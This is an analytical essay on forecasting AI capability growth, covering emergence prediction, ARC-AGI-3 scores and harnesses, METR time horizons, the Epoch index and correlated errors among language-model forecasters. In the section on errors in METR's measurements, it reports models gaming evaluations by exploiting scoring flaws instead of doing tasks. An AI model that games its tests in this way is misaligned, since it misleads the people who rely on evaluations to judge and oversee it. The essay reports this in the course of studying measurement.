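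$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

where $L$ is the model's training loss and $E$ is the loss at which it starts to improve. They fine-tuned with varying amounts of data $D$, fitted the relation $E = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$, and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a prediction of where the jump would come without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the relation to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that still performed at or near chance, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It succeeded with 4.3 times less compute than the jump required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K (math word problems), 2.3 times less on CoLA (grammar) and 1.9 times less on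 CommonsenseQA. Predictions from still earlier checkpoints failed. The GSM8K figure is a favorable estimate, because it counts the earliest success even though a later prediction narrowly failed.

A fourfold lead in compute gives little warning, because a developer could skip that whole range between one model and the next. According to figures in Wei and colleagues, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 used about 13 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter version. OpenAI has predicted a larger model's scores using models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but only on tasks where models were already improving.

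Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming test on which all three Llama 2 models scored close to zero. It predicted that scores would jump at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. The method can only predict jumps in abilities that someone has thought to test and can write training examples for.

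### Training the same model many times

Most scaling curves use one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size, using different random seeds. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually.

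Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in language models. To avoid the compute needed for training from scratch, they randomly reset the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Most copies failed to learn the format at 5%, and all of them learned it above 20%. The two groups also appeared with a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

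These results suggest that the size at which an AI ability first appears can depend largely on luck. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 10% chance of seeing the first success at the smallest size, a 27% chance at the second and a 38% chance at the third. Ten runs at the smallest size would have a 65% chance of showing that the ability was already possible there. Repeated runs of one climate model revealed a possible Atlantic shutdown in the same way.

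Nobody can afford to train the largest models hundreds of times, so the evidence comes from toy models and partly reset ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models trained entirely from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities again appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. These models are still far smaller than the ones whose abilities matter most. Runs with different seeds also share data and design, so adding more runs can't remove a shared bias.

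### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A recent jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to say what has improved. The test is a set of 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the setup ARC Prize uses to compare models.

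In hindsight the rise looks fairly regular. In log-odds, the best score increased by about 1.1 a month from March to July and by about 1.0 a month from July to September, so a single S-shaped curve fits all three scores, though three points are a weak test. Nobody could have seen this curve in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a post by the blogger ddxgz, relayed ARC Prize's scores for two models released after the test, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both were below the best score in March, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted almost no progress.

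The timing of the rise is also uncertain. When Astra came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude Fable 5, a leading competitor, had no published score. Some of the gain may therefore have come earlier than the scores show.

Part of the improvement came from tooling. A model plays the games through a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and stores information between turns. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. The table gives Astra's scores at four of the six reasoning effort levels ARC Prize tested.

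| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the gap between them is due to tooling. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the other, which suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the Standard harness was retaining what it had worked out.

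The best evidence for a gain in capability comes from comparing models on the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls it a "meaningful step change".

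Even on one harness, though, a low score can understate what a model can do. According to the news aggregator Particle News, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1% around the time of the launch. ARC Prize replied that the input format was not what held models back. One game is weak evidence, but if the figure is right, Claude already had some of the ability in March and the standard setup didn't bring it out.

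Scores probably also rose because developers worked on this test specifically, though that effect is the hardest to measure. ARC Prize (2026) paid $37,500 in a first round of prizes for open-source entries, and the winner was a small model that played by writing and running Python code. The scored games were withheld, but developers could practise on the public ones. Separating the effect of this preparation from general progress would require scores on similar games that nobody had prepared for.

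According to its post, ARC Prize wrongly expected before the launch that even an AI that solved a game would need substantially more moves than a person. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that works out a game's rules then plays it about as efficiently as people do. That would help explain why the scores rose so steeply, but the post cites no advance numerical forecast of the scores.

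## AI timelines built on the same time-horizon data

Many AI forecasters prefer to measure AI ability in a familiar unit, the time a person would need to do the same work, because a score such as 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to turn into a date for anything people care about. Their main source is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Forecasts based on METR's measurements often agree, but an error in the measurements would shift them all in the same direction.

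### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to complete a set of tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there are none. AI models attempt each task several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

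To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the probability of success on a task of length $t$, which is equivalent to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.6$, it is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

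METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against overinterpreting these numbers. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend. Its January 2026 update (METR, 2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The exponential form has some support, since it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. METR doesn't use an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

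### Many forecasts from one set of tasks

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025, has called METR's time-horizon series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Greenblatt (2025) used the series to revise his AGI forecasts in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The International AI Safety Report also relies on it, as Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

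These forecasters make their own calculations, but they use METR's tasks and its data on how long those tasks take people, and they usually assume exponential growth, as METR does. The UK government's AI Security Institute puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. METR's own fit for 50% horizons since 2023 is about 129 days, or 4.2 months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The match is a useful check on the arithmetic, but not on whether the tasks are representative or their lengths are right.

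Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who cites METR's series, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench as metrics that all show rapid exponential growth. But METR's suite includes five of the AI research tasks that make up RE-Bench.

### Dating the first month-long task

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI model will first have a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in early February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The number of doublings still needed was

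$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

At METR's three doubling times, 3.8 doublings take about 337, 497 or 746 days, which gives dates of January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028.

The three trends are not independent, although their results spread over more than a year. METR fitted them to overlapping sets of models, and all three calculations start from the same estimate of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

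| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Days at 89-day doubling | Days at 131-day doubling | Days at 196-day doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 hours | 119 | 175 | 263 |
| 12 hours | 337 | 497 | 746 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes | 402 | 594 | 892 |
| 5.3 hours | 441 | 651 | 978 |

If the starting time horizon is 12 hours, two of the three trends reach the threshold by the end of June 2027, so a simple count gives a probability of two in three. If it is 7 hours 11 minutes, only one trend does, and the probability falls to one in three. An error in the starting value shifts all three dates in the same direction, so it is hard to detect from the spread between the trends.

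The required success rate matters even more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of just over an hour, so it was about seven doublings away from a month of work at 80% success. At 131 days each, those doublings would take more than 900 days.

All these dates also rely on the trend continuing well beyond the data, because METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra suggests the trend might speed up, because a month-long project is easier to divide into separate pieces than an hour of debugging. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task.

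### Weighting the trends by past accuracy

A forecaster could weight the three trends by how well they would have predicted a later model, much as climate scientists weight models by their fit to past observations. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The slowest trend in this example has a doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months that METR announced in March 2025.

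If a trend's prediction is off by $d$ doublings, let its weight be proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$$

with $s$ equal to half a doubling. The last two columns show what the weights would be if Opus 4.5's true horizon were at either end of METR's 95% interval, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Weight at 320 minutes | Weight at 170 minutes | Weight at 729 minutes |
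| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | 150 minutes | 7% | 65% | below 0.1% |
| 131 days | 255 minutes | 62% | 35% | 2% |
| 89 days | 508 minutes | 31% | 0.5% | 98% |

The interval is wide enough that either the slowest or the fastest trend could get the most weight. The last two columns overstate the problem somewhat, because many of the same tasks determine both models' horizons, so errors in the two horizons partly cancel. Still, one comparison is not enough to determine the weights.

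The weights for 320 minutes give an average of about 470 days from Opus 4.6 to a month-long task, while equal weights give 540. Leaving out the public tasks would then delay the date by about 90 days, more than the weighting brought it forward.

The comparison also favors the 131-day and 89-day trends, because METR calculated them after Opus 4.5 came out and included the model in the fit, whereas it had published the seven-month trend beforehand. But the March 2025 paper also gave a faster doubling time of 118 days for models since 2024, according to Cotra. Starting from 60 minutes, that trend predicts 298 minutes, which is very close to the result. A good forecast was therefore available in advance, although METR's headline figure was the slower one.

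Cotra made a similar mistake the following January, when her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. She had relied mainly on the rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and concluded that extrapolating from the previous year alone would have given a better forecast. Favoring the trend that best fits the latest period is an informal kind of skill-weighting. It has the same weakness that hurt the weighted COVID-19 ensembles, since that trend may fail when the pace next changes.

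The AI 2027 scenario shows how quickly judgements about a forecast can change. It projected faster-than-exponential growth, with the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025 GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the projection. But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. By November 2026 the projection was ahead again, implying a horizon of months, while Benjamin Todd estimated that the best available models were at 30–40 hours.

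### Errors in the shared measurements

Weighting trends by their fit to METR's data can't reveal errors in the data, and METR and others have found several. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15. The models themselves hadn't changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

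In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Forecasters who had used the earlier figures had therefore all started from horizons that were too high.

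Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to allow for this. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

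The lengths of the longest tasks are especially uncertain. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, so METR estimated the lengths of the rest. It thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimated, which makes the best models look too capable. METR's rough correction lowers these models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

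ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which at a 131-day doubling time would shift the projected date at which AI reaches month-long tasks by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth in horizons would look too slow.

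The newest measurements are even harder to interpret because models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. The lowest estimate puts the model nearly four doublings short of a month of work, while the highest puts it past that threshold.

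Since May, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours measured with its January task suite are unreliable. In October, its page still listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning.

METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.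 The longer tasks help with the 16-hour ceiling, but the results suggest that a trend in automatically scored tasks may not hold for the rest of AI research.

### What the Epoch index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that a model with capability $C$ gets a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

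on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The index doesn't use human completion times, so errors in METR's timings can't affect it. Its steady rise is good evidence that AI progress extends beyond METR's tasks.

Forecasters can't use the index to confirm a date for a month-long task, however, because its points don't measure hours. They convert the points with a rule of thumb, which Naam gives as about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year. At that rate, the horizon would double about 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days.

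This result is largely circular, so it gives little independent support for METR's 131 days. The five-point rule comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons for the same models, so using it to convert the index into horizons tends to reproduce METR's trend. Todd's estimate of 30–40 hours has the same limitation, since he converted Anthropic's version of the index into task lengths.

Both series also sped up around 2024, and a shared measurement artefact could explain some of the acceleration. The same gain in accuracy per step can raise scores much more on long tasks than on short ones, as in the 20-step example from the previous section. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with longer ones, and the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time the trend steepened. Many of the harder reasoning benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also date from 2024 or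 later, and they tend to separate models more sharply than older benchmarks.

The acceleration could equally be real, because companies began training models to reason through long problems at about the same time. Nobody has cleanly separated the two explanations. Even if the acceleration is an artefact, the faster trend may still better predict future horizons, because the remaining tasks are long.

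### Evidence from inside AI companies

Better evidence would come from other tasks, timed by other people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. That pace is only slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023, and the estimate doesn't depend on METR's tasks or timings. But OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

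The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so there was much less progress at high reliability. Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine for Google. He calculates that estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay a threshold by about five doublings, or nearly two years at 131 days each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

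Spending and revenue depend on what people will pay for AI, so they could also provide evidence that doesn't come from a test. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. Such a series is still too short to extrapolate. If spending kept growing 62% a month, it would multiply by more than 300 in a year. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt AI.

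Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding have a different problem, which is that individual speed-ups don't translate directly into faster progress for a company. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees said in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly for that reason. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast.

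### One report behind many new timelines

Some forecasters model feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so their forecasts don't follow a fixed exponential trend. For example, the first doubling of the time horizon might take 131 days, and each later one 10% less time than the one before.

| Target, starting from 12 hours | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
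| --- | --- | --- |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 497 days | about 430 days |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 965 days | about 710 days |
| No limit | never | about 1,310 days |

The feedback hardly affects the nearest threshold but changes the distant ones completely. The two forecasts are therefore hard to distinguish using data from the early doublings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provided direct evidence of feedback. Infobae reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

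The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, and it depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest of these models was 1.7. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. The difference matters for forecasting because a faster rate may continue, whereas a jump may not happen again.

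According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't easily judge between these views because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The report nevertheless changed many forecasts at once. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes an update from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters now all think an AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had put his median at about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They name the METR report as the biggest reason for the change.

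Several of these forecasters had earlier underestimated the pace of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given the observed acceleration a probability of about 4%. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Those errors are a good reason to take faster progress seriously, but the forecasters' new agreement adds little to the report itself. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

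METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If that range applied to a 131-day doubling time, going from 12-hour to month-long tasks would take between 166 and 382 days. Forecasters who all adopt the central estimate of 1.9 will predict about 262 days, so the spread of their forecasts will not reflect that seven-month range.

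## Language models as a crowd of forecasters

Many of the forecasters in the previous section relied on the same data. A growing number of forecasters are language models, which share even more data because companies train them on much the same text. People still ask several models the same question and average the answers, as they would with a panel of experts.

### From one model to a crowd

GPT-4 on its own did poorly against the human crowd in a forecasting tournament, so Schoenegger and colleagues combined twelve models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). The published paper reports that on 31 yes-or-no questions, the models' combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future?* attributes the gain to errors that balance out. Asking a dozen models also costs far less than convening a panel.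 In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for AI systems, 86% of the winners who answered a survey combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

The models' errors balance out only if they differ, and they probably often don't. The models learn from overlapping internet text, with the same narratives and gaps. Companies then train them in similar ways to give answers that people rate highly, which may make the models similarly confident. They also share a basic design, the transformer.

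*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for those factors.

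Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even people with nothing in common would often choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link with accuracy, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Still, a forecaster who combines the most accurate models available will probably get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

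### Three models on 568 questions

Theodor Spiro tested forecasts directly in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and descriptions of 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, without web search. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, scored 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of members, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3.)

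The models' Brier scores were 0.16–0.18, much worse than the 0.084 of Metaculus's human community. Even these scores may overstate the models' skill, because their training data probably included some of the outcomes. Spiro therefore removed the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The models' scores worsened to 0.21–0.25 and the community's to 0.100, while the mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78. The filter removes only correct answers, and the models may have forecast some of those without having seen the outcomes, so their true scores probably lie between the two sets.

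All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The twelve models in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* had shown a similar bias towards yes. This bias leads models to overestimate the probability of a crossing when asked whether a quantity will cross a threshold, but may lead them to underestimate it when asked whether the quantity will stay below. Asking both versions and averaging the two implied probabilities of a crossing should cancel the bias towards yes, but not errors from mistaken beliefs about the subject.

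The lean was largest on technology questions, at about 25 points, but that figure comes from only 24 questions. Metaculus's human forecasters had leaned the same way by the same amount on technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. Across five subjects, the models' average errors correlated with the human community's earlier errors at 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from what people had written. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but if he is right, adding people to a crowd of models may do little to correct those biases.

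### The coin-toss objection

Much of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors could arise without any shared bias, so it doesn't prove that the models think alike. Suppose two people each forecast a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although nobody could have made better forecasts.

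To see where the correlation comes from, let $p$ be a forecast, $o$ the outcome and $q$ the best probability anyone could have given with the information available. Then

$$p - o = (p - q) + (q - o)$$

The first part is the forecaster's avoidable error. The second is chance, and it is identical for everyone who forecasts the same event. If two forecasters' avoidable errors are independent with variance $v$, and chance contributes variance $u$, their total errors have the correlation

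$$\frac{u}{u+v}$$

For fair coins, $u$ is 0.25. If each forecaster also misjudges every coin independently, typically by 20 percentage points, $v$ is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.86. This is higher than Spiro's figure, even though the forecasters share no bias.

Spiro's numbers allow a rough correction for chance. Suppose the Metaculus community's forecasts were the best possible, so that chance accounts for all of its 0.084. With their constant lean towards yes removed, the models' errors have an average variance of about 0.16. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance leaves avoidable errors with a correlation of about 0.5, so three such models count as about 1.5 independent ones. If the community made avoidable errors too, the true correlation is higher. If the community had news that none of the models could have known, part of the 0.5 reflects missing information rather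 than shared misjudgement.

A better measure would separate four things that a single correlation mixes or misses:

- chance in the outcomes, which no forecaster can avoid
- a constant lean, which a correlation leaves out
- errors on particular questions that several models make together
- random variation between repeated answers from one model

Researchers can measure the random variation by repeating runs, and they can use a strong reference forecast to approximate the chance of an event. They could also calculate the same correlation for individual people on the same questions, since chance would affect people and models equally. Spiro compares his result with a correlation of 0.1–0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. The multiple-choice tests avoid the coin-toss problem because each question has a fixed answer.

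### Which model is hardest to replace?

If models overlap this much, a somewhat weaker model with different errors may improve a crowd more than another strong one would. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model. They work at Mantic, which sells AI forecasts. From a Metaculus tournament, they took 113 yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and July 2025. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. All five models received research gathered in advance from sources available at the time.

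The researchers asked how best to divide five forecasts per question among the models. They scored all 101 possible teams with at most three forecasts from any one model, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it.

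| Model removed | Points lost by the best team |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly interchangeable. In a separate comparison of mixtures, combining those two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one alone, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points.

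The result is plausible, but the ranking makes it look more certain than it is. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, and they give no confidence intervals. Because the score depends on the logarithm of the probability, a single event that one team gave a 5% chance and another gave 10% would change the average gap between their scores by 0.9 points if it happened. Two such questions could account for Grok's whole contribution.

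They also measured diversity by how far the forecasts differed from one another, without using the outcomes. That avoids the coin-toss problem, but a model can differ from the rest because it is wrong. The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, and a bad forecast raises both terms. For example, if an event happens and two forecasters both gave it 60%, their average has a squared error of 0.16. Two who gave it 40% and 80% disagree more, but their average has the same error.

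### Weights for accuracy and weights for difference

A small example shows how the two kinds of weighting differ. Models A and B each have an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.9. Model C is less accurate, with an error variance of 1.2, but its errors correlate at only 0.3 with those of A and B.

| Method | Weights on A, B and C | Error variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the best models | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |
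| The two best models | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.95 |
| Accuracy only | 35%, 35%, 29% | 0.71 |
| Equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy and correlation | 29%, 29%, 42% | 0.69 |

The best method gives the largest weight to the least accurate model. But nearly all of the improvement comes from including C at all, and the choice between the last three rows hardly matters. In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the correlation between each pair of models, and 15 models have 105 pairs. Equal weights on a deliberately varied set of models will often do about as well.

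In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, without web search, to forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold. He combined their answers with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the forecasts into a probability. He fitted the weights to 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that had resolved after every model's training data ended. The regression had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average (lower is better). The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and at −0.08 with its accuracy. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

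This supports weighting for diversity, with reservations. A correlation of 0.48 among only 15 models would arise by chance about 7% of the time. More importantly, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the regression. Much of the apparent gain may come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%. The regression did learn something, because it ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. But it beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

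Douven also found that weighting language models by their record on the original 208 questions would partly have rewarded them for remembering the answers, because many of those questions had resolved before the newer models' training ended. On all 208, the average of the large commercial models beat that of the small ones by 36%. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth there, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth.

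Neither study reports how a crowd weighted only by past accuracy would have performed on new questions, so the comparison still relies more on theory than on data. Future tests will also have to compare crowds of equal size. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) formed 498 groups of 2 to 25 models, and the larger groups both scored better and were more varied, so diversity could appear to help even if it had no effect.

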